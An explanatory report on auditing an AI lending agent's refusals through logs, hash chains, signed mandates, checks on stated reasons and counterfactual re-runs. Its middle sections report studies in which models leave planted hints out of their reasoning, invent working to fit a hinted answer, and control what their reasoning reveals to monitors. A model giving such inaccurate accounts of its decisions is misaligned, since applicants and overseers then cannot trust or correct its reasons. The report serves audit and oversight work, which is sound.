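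A developer can record the content on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put references to it on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes. However, according to its page, a common format for those references has yet to be defined, so each lender has to devise its own.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of fields as it stood when the conventions moved to a separate repository, has no field for some things that an explanation needs: a policy version, a human review, a decision's outcome, a reason code and a hash of the content. Its "evaluation explanation" field holds an evaluator's comment on the quality of a model's answer, not the reason for a decision about a person. Another field counts the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model used for reasoning, so a default trace could record how long the reasoning was without including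 any of it.

These omissions make sense in a tool for finding slow, expensive or faulty calls. A lender can add its own fields and link each trace to a decision record. It should also note which version of the conventions it uses, because the field names may change. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August.

### A hash chain with three entries

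*Tamper evidence* is a property of a log that allows others to detect later changes or deletions. The usual way to get it is a hash chain, in which each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function.

In a toy example, the hash function adds the previous hash to the number in the new entry, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the code 2 stands for a refusal.

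| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if €620 becomes €720 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing payments, 620 | 7 × (0 + 620) = 4,340 | 340 | 040 |
| Income, 2,400 | 7 × (340 + 2,400) = 19,180 | 180 | 080 |
| Refusal, 2 | 7 × (180 + 2) = 1,274 | 274 | 574 |

Suppose someone at the lender later changes the €620 to €720. Payments would then take 1,030 ÷ 2,400, or about 42.9%, of income, and the policy would have required a refusal. The change would hide that the agent used its judgement. But the first hash should now be 040, and the log still contains 340, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice.

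A more careful forger would recalculate all three hashes. The chain would be consistent again, but end in 574 instead of 274. Only someone who had received 274 before the change could detect the forgery. The lender therefore has to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, such as a service that adds a trusted timestamp. Without that, a hash chain offers little protection against the organisation that keeps it.

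The toy function would fail in practice because an entry of 1,620 also gives 340. Standard functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible hashes that finding another entry with the same hash is impractical.

An intact chain with an outside timestamp proves that nobody has altered the entries since that time, but not that the entries were true or complete. If the credit agency wrongly reported payments of €620, the chain preserves the error. If the platform never recorded that the agent opened the employment note, every hash will still match.

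### Signed mandates

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines a hash chain with a *mandate*, modelled on the civil-law contract under which one person acts for another. The mandate identifies the agent and the person or organisation that authorises it. It lists the tools the agent may use and the limits on each, and states the conditions and period of validity and whether the agent may pass its authority on. The person granting the authority signs the mandate digitally.

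A proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, checks every tool call against the mandate without using a language model. It allows the call, holds it until a human confirms it, or blocks it. It blocks any call the mandate does not cover. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it.

The lender could sign a mandate that lets the agent read credit files on its own but requires a clerk to confirm any refusal between 35% and 40%. If the lender instead let those refusals go out automatically, the signature would show who made that choice, which Spain's data protection authority expects controllers to document.

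The proxy's log entry for each call includes the version of the mandate, the result of each condition and the chained hash. To limit the personal data in the log, Racioppi replaces sensitive values with hashes. If the lender had kept the original value, it could later produce it and prove that it matches. But a hash alone would protect a monthly payment poorly, because anyone could hash every plausible amount until one matched. Adding a secret random number to each value before hashing prevents this.

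Racioppi reports no measurements, only targets for future tests, such as a log entry for every call even when the proxy restarts or the decision service fails. Racioppi also acknowledges that an operator could suppress entries before the next outside timestamp, and that a mandate limits an agent's authority without improving its judgement. Racioppi considers provable completeness and integrity decisive for Article 12 of the AI Act, but the article's wording does not go that far. In the loan case, such a log could prove that the agent had authority to refuse at 38.75%, but it would not show why the agent refused.

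### Checking the agent's stated reason

In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) check the reason an agent gives for an action before the action takes place. The agent must give its reason by filling in a form with the purpose of the request, the tool, the rules it relies on, the expected effect, the risk, its uncertainty, and any untrusted material it has read. It must also supply hashes of the current request, policy and data.

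The server compares these claims with facts it holds independently. It allows the action if everything matches and the risk is not high. It sends the case to a person if the risk is high or if information is missing or uncertain, and it denies the action if a claim contradicts an essential fact. Ordinary access controls still apply, and the strictest result takes effect, so an agent cannot gain permissions by explaining itself well.

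The amount an agent requests must not exceed the amount it claimed, and the claimed amount must not exceed the amount authorised. Suppose an agent is authorised to export up to 50 customer records, claims that it will export 20, and then requests 30. The server denies the request, even though 30 is below the limit, because the agent's stated reason covers only 20.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 136 scenarios they wrote themselves, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. The full check let through none of those 96. Accepting any written justification let through 62.5% of them, and checking only that the form was complete let through 57.3%. The comparison shows that requiring a justification does little good if nobody checks it. The full check's perfect score is less informative, because the expected answers came from the same rules that the program applies.

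In a second test, the check was connected to a working system that could create drafts but not carry them out. It forwarded none of 48 serious contradictions and all 20 of the cases that it should have forwarded. In a third test, four open-weight models tried to fill in the form. Their first attempts led to the expected result in 71 of 96 cases, and asking them to correct their answers lowered the total to 66. Two models succeeded every time, while one succeeded in 7 of 24 cases. None of the tests carried out a real action or involved human reviewers, and the code is not public.

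A lender could adapt the idea by making its agent submit the ratio, the policy version and the outcome with every refusal. The server would recalculate 930 ÷ 2,400 and reject a claim of 41%, or one based on an old policy. But it would accept "refused because the ratio is 38.75%" whether or not the employment note had decided the outcome, because it has no independent information about what influenced the model. Zhu and Wang write that the check's value is "not to reveal why a model reasoned as it did".

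### Failures and how they show

Missing retrievals are easiest to spot when the agent's output contains a fact that is not in the log. If the refusal had mentioned an eight-month employment gap and the log had no entry for a note, the agent must have got the information in some unrecorded way. The output often gives no such clue, so the lender should compare its log with the access records of the systems the agent reads from. This comparison can run automatically every night.

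Each agent needs its own account, and every log entry should include the agent's version number. When several agents share one service account, all their entries carry the same name, and the account may appear to work on hundreds of cases in the same second or to use tools that no single agent should have.

If customer data are overwritten after a decision, repeating the calculation can give a different answer. Suppose the applicant pays off a debt after the refusal and the existing payments fall to €520. The ratio calculated from the live record is now 830 ÷ 2,400, or about 34.6%, so the agent seems to have refused someone whom the policy required it to approve. With a saved copy of the credit file, a reviewer can repeat the calculation using the original figures. A hash alone would reveal that the data had changed, but the reviewer could not recover the original figures from it.

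If the vendor updates a model but keeps its name, recording the names of the requested and answering models won't show the change. The lender may only see a sudden shift in the refusal rate or in the wording of reasons, even though it changed nothing itself. To detect such updates, the lender can run a fixed set of invented applications every week and investigate when the results shift. Each application should be run several times, because outputs vary even when the model stays the same.

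The platform should save the agent's reasons before it carries out a refusal, and mark anything written later as a later account, so that the two aren't confused. The timestamp then shows when the agent gave its reason, though the agent may have refused for a different one. Reasons written after a refusal often have a later timestamp. If someone has removed or changed the timestamp, the text may still refer to information that arrived after the refusal, such as a point from the applicant's complaint. A reason code with no matching text in any model output is another sign that the reason was added later.

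## Whether chain-of-thought records count as explanations

Suppose the invented lender has saved the whole chain of thought from the model call that produced the refusal:

> Existing payments of €620 plus the new instalment of €310 make €930. Net income is €2,400, so payments would take 38.75%. Policy 7 approves up to 35% and refuses above 40%, so this one needs judgement. The payment ratio is too high. Refuse.

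The model's input included the note about the employment gap, but the text it wrote does not mention the note. The lender would like to tidy the text, send it to the applicant and treat its duty to explain as met.

### The argument for accepting the text

The lender has a reasonable case that the record counts as an explanation. The model wrote the text before it gave its decision, so it can't be an excuse invented after a complaint. The text concerns this applicant and uses their figures, unlike the general descriptions of scoring methods that European courts have rejected. It is also in ordinary language.

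There is also a technical argument for treating a chain of thought as an explanation. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can affect the decision, unlike a commentary added later. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They think this is a mistake unless someone verifies the text by other means.

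The order of the written reasoning also doesn't reliably show when the model reached its decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research, known as "Reasoning Theater", that examined models' internal activity and found that some settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning. In the lender's case, the word "refuse" comes last in the text, but the model may have settled on a refusal as early as the first line.

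A lender also cannot count on the text staying readable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model's reasoning is more compressed than its predecessors' and contains more unclear phrases. The institute could generally still follow the reasoning, but an applicant might need a plain-language version, which would be a new text that someone has to check.

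### What the law needs the text to report

The argument against accepting a chain of thought as an explanation is that the law requires an account of what actually led to the decision, which a chain of thought may not give. On this view, the text alone cannot satisfy the duty to explain.

EU and US law both support requiring explanations to reflect how a decision was actually made. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the official interpretation of Regulation B requires the factors "actually considered". But neither requires an account of the computation inside the model, so it would be unfair to reject a chain of thought merely because it doesn't describe that computation.

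Barez and colleagues illustrate why with an example from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of similar sums. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it falsely described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. If the lending agent gave a similarly false account of how it added €620 and €310, it would make no difference to the applicant, who can check that the total is €930.

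Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought: the reasoning must be sound, the stated reasons must affect the answer, and the text must disclose all the relevant causes. They do not require each sentence to match a step in the model's computation. Of the three possible failures, an undisclosed cause harms the applicant most, so the lender needs to know how often a factor that changes a model's decision is missing from its reasoning text.

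### Results for current models

OpenAI tested this directly in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In its "intervention tests", researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether its answers shift. They then use a second model to judge from the chain of thought whether the change influenced the answer. In one set of health questions and one set of tasks involving destructive actions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained "an independent-looking rationale", even when the model wrote at length. The payment ratio in the loan refusal could be the same kind of rationale.

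Across all the tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, especially at medium reasoning effort. Most of the gap closed when the two models wrote similar amounts. OpenAI concludes that Astra has less tendency, and less need, to put its reasoning into words.

The UK institute measured that need by testing models on competition mathematics without letting them write any reasoning. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol can solve half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and that Astra can solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's estimate may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, comparing a ratio with two thresholds and reading a short note is much easier than solving a half-hour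 mathematics problem. A model like Astra could probably make the whole loan decision without writing anything, so whatever it does write may leave out some of the factors that affected the decision.

The results were better on one set of health questions, which were built around a patient's opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the planted change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, although Astra's chain of thought still tended to conceal the change's influence. The lender should therefore save the final output as well as the reasoning, since a factor can appear in one and not the other.

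Other vendors publish less on this point. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose, and finds that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's own audits still find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover faithfulness systematically.

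Researchers have also begun to ask whether models can control what their reasoning reveals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought far better than earlier models when instructed to, but could not hide reasoning that a hard task required. In June, Anthropic had reported that an earlier model's awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized".

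These findings matter most to people who fear that a model will deceive its overseers. The lender has a more ordinary problem, because an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can still leave out the note. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond examining the chain of thought, a remedy that applies to both problems.

### The hint experiments

These tests use a method from a 2023 study, in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a group of tasks. Their explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

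Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, edited the reasoning itself, cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, and checked whether the answer changed. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", so its answer did not depend on that written step.

Newer models are trained to write long chains of thought, which many people hoped would be more reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions twice, once without help and once with a planted hint pointing to a particular option. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured the option or a visual mark beside it. Others were hints a model ought to report, such as a message that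 it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

The researchers looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted option when given the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. The hint had very probably changed the answer in these cases, so a complete account would mention it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The texts that left out the hint were typically longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

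Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". It produced several lines of working that ended in 4, inventing some of the arithmetic. Anyone who read only the working would have thought the model had calculated the result.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* applied the hint method to 12 models that anyone can download. In 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, it searched the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. A lender that kept only the agent's final statement of reasons would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases, compared with roughly one in eight if it had also kept the reasoning.

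That is a much better result than Chen and colleagues found, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A text can contain a word from the hint without saying that the hint affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper, shows how much the result depends on the scoring method. A language model judging whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint passed 69.7% of cases, while a combination of keyword rules and other models passed 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about hints that encouraged the tested model to agree with a user or stay consistent with something earlier. Every family of models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

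Models also omit influences on their answers when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes a test in which models were asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and argued plausibly for each answer. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These low rates are encouraging, but the test detects only a bias strong enough to make a model contradict itself. It would not flag the lending agent, which refused the applicant only once and so gave no second answer to compare with the first.

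### Evidence that the text is informative

Other researchers think the hint experiments make chains of thought look worse than they are. A multiple-choice hint is so easy to use that the model doesn't need to write about it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that a model could use only by working through them, and the models almost always wrote about the hints. That year, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they need that reasoning to do the task.

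On this evidence, a chain of thought is most reliable for hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues, recommends using it to look for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may not last. A monitor that looks for trouble across many runs is valuable even if it catches only nine problems in ten, but a lender has to certify the reasons for each decision and breaks the law every time it gives an applicant the wrong one. The loan refusal is also an easy task, so METR's result helps the lender little.

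Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a more basic objection. It argues that the hint experiments mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave something out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the "unfaithful" texts were faithful by other measures. The models also mentioned the hint much more often when they were given more room to write.

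This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it does not help the lender much. If the employment gap was a principal reason for the refusal, Regulation B requires the lender to disclose it, whether the omission was a distortion or a side effect of compression. The finding about room to write is more useful in practice, because a lender can set its agent to reason at greater length and instruct it to comment on every document it reads.

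There is also direct evidence that models can describe their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had one model predict how another would answer slightly altered versions of a question. The predictor sometimes saw the other model's explanation of its original answer and sometimes did not. The researchers then calculated

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

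Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations given by 18 leading models help a predictor guess the models' decisions when the inputs are altered, and found that they do. For example, if a predictor guessed a lending agent's decisions correctly in 60% of altered applications, and in 75% after reading its reasons, the gain would be 15 percentage points. This is a good measure for the law's purposes, since an applicant also wants to predict what would happen if they changed something. But the gain is an average, so an agent could score well even if its reasons for one refusal were misleading.

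Larger models seem to be better at saying what would change their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Lanham and colleagues had found larger models to be less faithful, but they measured something different. Both findings can be right, because a larger model may depend less on the text it writes and still be better at identifying what would change its answer.

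### What silence about the note is worth

None of these experiments involved loans, so the lender cannot apply their percentages to its own refusals. A rough calculation still shows how much the lender could infer from the agent not mentioning the note.

Suppose the agent read a note about an employment gap in each of 100 refusals, and the note affected 40 of them. Suppose also that the chain of thought never gives the note as a reason when the note had no effect. The columns use two rates from the hint experiments, 25% and 88%, for how often the chain of thought mentions an actual influence.

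| | Mentioned in 25% of cases | Mentioned in 88% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Note mattered, text mentions it | 10 | 35 |
| Note mattered, text is silent | 30 | 5 |
| Note did not matter, text is silent | 60 | 60 |
| Share of silent texts where the note mattered | 30 ÷ 90 = 33% | 5 ÷ 65 = 8% |

Before reading the text, the lender would put the chance that the note mattered at 40%. If the text doesn't mention the note, that chance falls only to 33% at the lower rate, so the lender learns almost nothing. At the higher rate it falls to about 8%, which is real evidence, but the lender would still give the applicant an incomplete reason in about one of every 13 cases where the text omits the note. The lender does not know which rate applies to its agent. It could find out by testing the agent on applications where it has established by other means that a note mattered.

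### When the vendor keeps the reasoning

Many lenders could not offer the chain of thought as an explanation because they never receive it. In 2025, the developer interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally returned a summary of the reasoning for their newest models. They could also return an encrypted item that the developer can store but not read. The developer sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. The terms vary by model and contract, so a lender has to check them for the exact version it uses, and again when it upgrades.

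Vendors have reasons to withhold the raw text. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They want vendors to share it with qualified outsiders, meaning evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. METR has already seen raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms. The proposal does not include ordinary business customers, so the lender would be no better off even if vendors accepted it in full.

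A reasoning summary is a weaker record than the chain of thought itself. The chain of thought may omit the note, or the summary may omit it even when the chain of thought discussed it at length, and the lender cannot tell which has happened. Sometimes the summary is missing too. During the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A loan decision is far shorter, but the lender should still log a missing summary as missing, so that nobody assumes there was nothing to summarize.

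The vendor's secrecy does not reduce what the lender owes the applicant. The lender also cannot use the trade-secret procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because it has no text to submit. It can negotiate access, or run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and keep everything the model writes. Running its own model would also let it repeat a decision on the same version. But either way, the chain of thought it obtains may not mention the note.

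### People rationalise too

A lender might object that this holds its agent to a higher standard than its staff. The law accepts a loan officer's stated reasons without examining the mental process behind them, even though psychologists have known for decades that people give confident but wrong accounts of their own choices. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Turpin and colleagues later found similar errors in language models' explanations of their answers.

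It would be unreasonable to demand a complete account of a model's internal computation when nobody demands one of a clerk's brain activity. But when someone challenges a decision, courts compare the stated reason with the rest of the evidence rather than simply accepting it.

In American employment law, a jury that finds an employer's stated reason false may infer that the real reason was discrimination. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), and courts often follow a similar approach in credit discrimination cases. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary had said he was responding to a request from the Justice Department, but documents showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had sought such a request.

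Courts are also wary of reasons that appear late. In *Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal considered a council that had refused to house a family because it did not believe they had been harassed. Once the case was in court, an official said the council would have refused them even if it had accepted that they were harassed. The court would not let the council rely on the new reason and quashed the decision. The census and housing cases concern public bodies, and a private lender is not bound by the same rules. But a judge deciding whether to believe a lender will also ask when it first gave its reason and whether the documents support it.

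A saved chain of thought has the advantage of being produced around the time of the decision. It fits the other evidence less well, because the log shows that the agent opened the employment note and the chain of thought does not account for it. A clerk who had left the same gap would have to answer questions about the note. The clerk's answers might be wrong, but the clerk would give them under oath, would remember at least part of the day and could be fired for lying.

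When the agent is asked the same questions, the model generates a new answer, with no memory of the run beyond what the lender gives it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether such answers can be trusted by inserting false reasons into models' chains of thought, for example that a model should leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The inserted reasons changed what the models produced, but their answers did not disclose this. An agent's later account is therefore a kind of evidence that courts already distrust when it comes from people, and there are fewer ways to test the agent's account by questioning.

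The lender can give the agent the same application again without the note and see whether the decision changes, a test it could never use on a clerk. It therefore has less excuse for accepting the agent's explanation without checking it than for accepting a clerk's.

### Three ways to use the text

The lender should not send the applicant the chain of thought as the explanation. It might be incomplete, and the applicant would have no way to find out. Even an accurate one would often make a poor letter. A long one may include several ideas that were raised and then rejected, so the applicant cannot tell which reason prevailed, and it may contain personal data about other people. Under Regulation B, the lender would still have to pick out the principal reasons.

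A chain of thought is safe to rely on only when other evidence proves it correct. If the applicant's payments had been 43% of income, the lender's policy would have required a refusal, and a chain of thought that gave the ratio as the reason would have been correct. But the lender could have written the same explanation from the figures and the policy alone.

The chain-of-thought text is much more useful as a source for drafting an explanation. A clerk can check each statement in the text against the log, then compare the text with the "Also read" field of the decision record. Here that field lists the employment note, which is missing from the text, so the clerk knows to investigate the note before writing that the ratio was the reason.

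In a dispute, the chain of thought is stronger evidence against the lender than for it. Suppose it had included "recent employment gap, income may not last, refuse" and the letter had mentioned only the payment ratio. The applicant's lawyer would have a record, made at the time by the lender's own system, that contradicts the letter. The lender could argue that the sentence had no effect on the outcome, but it would have to prove this. A chain of thought that omitted the note would not help the lender as much, because models often fail to mention what influenced them.

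The reasoning text can also show mistakes that don't appear in an action log. If the agent had received the correct income of €2,400 but written "income €2,040" in its reasoning, it would have calculated a ratio of about 45.6%, which would require a refusal under the policy. The log would show a successful income check and no error. The lender should still test whether the mistake affected the decision. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote 16 for the long side of a triangle, then used the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment and got the right answer.

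## Producing an explanation by re-running the decision

An action log records what happened in one run, so it doesn't show the lender what the agent would have decided if the applicant had earned more or if the employment note had been missing. To make a counterfactual statement, the lender needs either a fixed rule for calculating the other outcome or a way to re-run the decision with one input changed. Explaining the loan refusal requires both, because the lending policy is a fixed rule below 35% and above 40% but leaves the choice to the agent in between.

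### Counterfactuals from the rule

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a decision was made because certain variables had certain values, and that a different decision would have been made if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. Such a statement should help the person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and none of these aims requires them to know how the model works internally.

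The invented policy requires approval when payments take no more than 35% of income. Changing one figure at a time gives three counterfactuals.

| Figure changed | Calculation | Approval requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net income, now €2,400 | 930 ÷ 0.35 = 2,657.14 | About €2,658 a month |
| Existing payments, now €620 | 0.35 × 2,400 − 310 = 530 | €90 a month less |
| New instalment, now €310 | 0.35 × 2,400 − 620 = 220 | €220 a month |

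Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals where that is more helpful than giving only the smallest change, because people can change some things more easily than others. This applicant probably can't earn another €258 a month, but could borrow about 29% less over the same term.

These figures show only how to leave the band of judgement, so the lender still has to test the note.

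### Why asking the agent is not enough

The lender could ask the agent what would have changed its decision, but the answer is a guess until someone tests it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They then asked each model to change the input so that its prediction would flip, and gave it the changed input in a fresh conversation to check whether the prediction flipped.

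Without further instructions, the models usually flipped the prediction by changing far more than necessary. To get a house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house the test allowed in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models mostly changed too little, and average success on the income task fell from 97% to 36%.

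A lending agent that made the first mistake might tell the applicant to earn €10,000 a month, which is true but useless. The second mistake is worse because the agent might say that an instalment of €300 would have been enough, and the applicant would apply again at 38.3% and probably be refused again.

These models are now old, and larger models do better at this task. But a sensible-looking prompt can make the edits less likely to flip the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found this when the researchers told models to name the main reason for a prediction before editing the text, although the edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important. The lender can use the agent's answers as suggestions for what to test.

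### The re-run procedure

A *re-run* repeats a recorded decision, either unchanged or with one input altered. The procedure has six steps:

1. Restore the recorded inputs and versions, meaning everything the agent received and the prompt, model, settings and policy it used.
2. Repeat the decision unchanged to measure how stable it is.
3. Alter one factor and repeat the decision as many times as before, then do the same for each other factor.
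4. Compare the outcomes with those of the unchanged version.
5. Draft the notice from the factors that made a difference.
6. Check every statement in the notice against the results.

The first step depends on how well the lender organised its records. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test on 44 records of agents developing trading strategies. When the files were sorted by stage of work and linked to one another, an auditing model found all the requested evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unsorted, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and no decisions could be replayed. The replay reused the model's saved proposal instead of requesting a new one, so the test measured the quality of the records, not whether the model would make the same proposal again.

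A lender that repeats the unchanged decision only a few times will overestimate its stability. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives the arithmetic for a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that all k runs agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ,

which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. A lender that stopped at three would usually conclude that such an agent never wavers.

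Software can also make an agent look more stable than it is. In Khatchadourian's experiments, when the program could not find a valid decision in a model's output, it filled in a default, and the logs did not distinguish defaults from real decisions. A lender whose software treats unreadable output as a refusal would mistake repeated errors for consistent decisions, so it should count failed runs separately.

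Deleting the employment note removes the information about the gap, but it also leaves the file without any note. The lender can separate the two effects by also running a version with a harmless note of similar length, such as one confirming the applicant's address.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. An employment gap might count against an applicant at 38.75% but make no difference at 35.5%. A lender that suspects this has to test the two factors together.

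### Testing the note

Suppose the lender runs the application 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, and gets these results:

| Version | Approved | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged, with the note | 2 | 18 |
| Note removed | 13 | 7 |

If the note had no effect, the 15 approvals would fall into the two groups by chance. Under that assumption, a two-sided Fisher exact test gives a probability of about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,300, for a split at least this uneven, so the lender should conclude that the note mattered.

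A single run of each version could easily have failed to show this, because the chance of getting a refusal with the note and an approval without it is 0.90 × 0.65, or about 59%.

The results describe how the agent tends to behave, but the applicant wants to know about one refusal. At these rates, the agent would refuse about 90 of 100 runs with the note and 35 of 100 without it. At most 35 of the 90 refusals would have happened without the note, so at least 55 of them, or 61%, depended on it. It is therefore more likely than not that this refusal depended on the note, although estimates from 20 runs are rough.

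If the agent had approved 5 of 20 applications without the note, the result would have been less clear, with p at about 0.41. The note could still have mattered, because 20 runs are too few to detect such a difference reliably. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 10% to 25%, the lender would need about 100 runs of each version. Testing many factors also risks false positives, because at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, about one in 20 factors that have no effect will appear to matter.

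Two approvals in the 20 unchanged runs mean that the applicant was a little unlucky. Ten would mean that the outcome was close to a coin toss, and no list of reasons could properly explain why this applicant was refused and an identical one approved. In that case, the lender should give the application to a person for a new decision.

### The wrong notice and the corrected one

Before running these tests, the lender might have sent this:

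> We refused your application because your debt payments, including the new loan, would take 38.75% of your income. We would have approved an instalment of €220 or less.

The figures are correct, but the notice wrongly presents the ratio as the whole reason. An applicant who followed its advice would get a smaller loan than they needed, even though explaining the gap might have got them the full amount.

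A corrected notice could read:

> We refused your application for two reasons. Your debt payments, including the new loan, would take 38.75% of your net income (€930 of €2,400). Our automated system also found a note on your file about a gap in your employment and counted the gap against you. We approve applications when debt payments would take up to 35% of net income and refuse them above 40%. Between those limits, the system decides each case. It approved your application in 2 of 20 tests with the note and 13 of 20 without it. Under our policy, we would have approved your application despite the note if the new instalment had been €220 or less, your existing payments €530 or less, or your net income at least €2,658. You can ask us for a copy of the note, correct it, or explain the gap. You can also ask for a member of staff to reconsider the decision.

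The ratio stays in the notice because it put the application in the band, and because the agent still refused 7 of 20 applications without the note. Because of those refusals, the notice does not promise approval if the applicant explains the employment gap. An American lender would need much less text and could list "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "gap in employment" as the principal reasons.

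The sixth step applies to the third paragraph in particular. The lender calculated the figures there from its policy, so they are true only if the agent follows the policy. The lender should run the application repeatedly with an instalment of €220 and the note included. If the agent refuses the application in any of these runs, the lender has found a fault in the agent and can't send the sentence as it stands.

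Software should run the tests and count the results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes this approach for auditing trading agents, with ordinary software producing the evidence, a language model only drafting findings from it, and a person signing them off. The reviewer should read the records themselves rather than rely on the model's summary. A clerk approving the corrected notice would therefore open the table of results.

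If the gap was parental leave, or an illness that the lender was not allowed to consider, a better notice does not make the refusal lawful. The lender has to reconsider the application as well as explain the refusal.

### What can spoil a re-run

How well a re-run explains a decision depends on how closely it matches the original conditions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces differences between runs to several sources, including the random choice of words, the vendor's computers, the text assembled for the model, the software that interprets its output, and the outside data it receives. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, addresses only the first of these, so the result may still differ if, for example, a customer record has changed.

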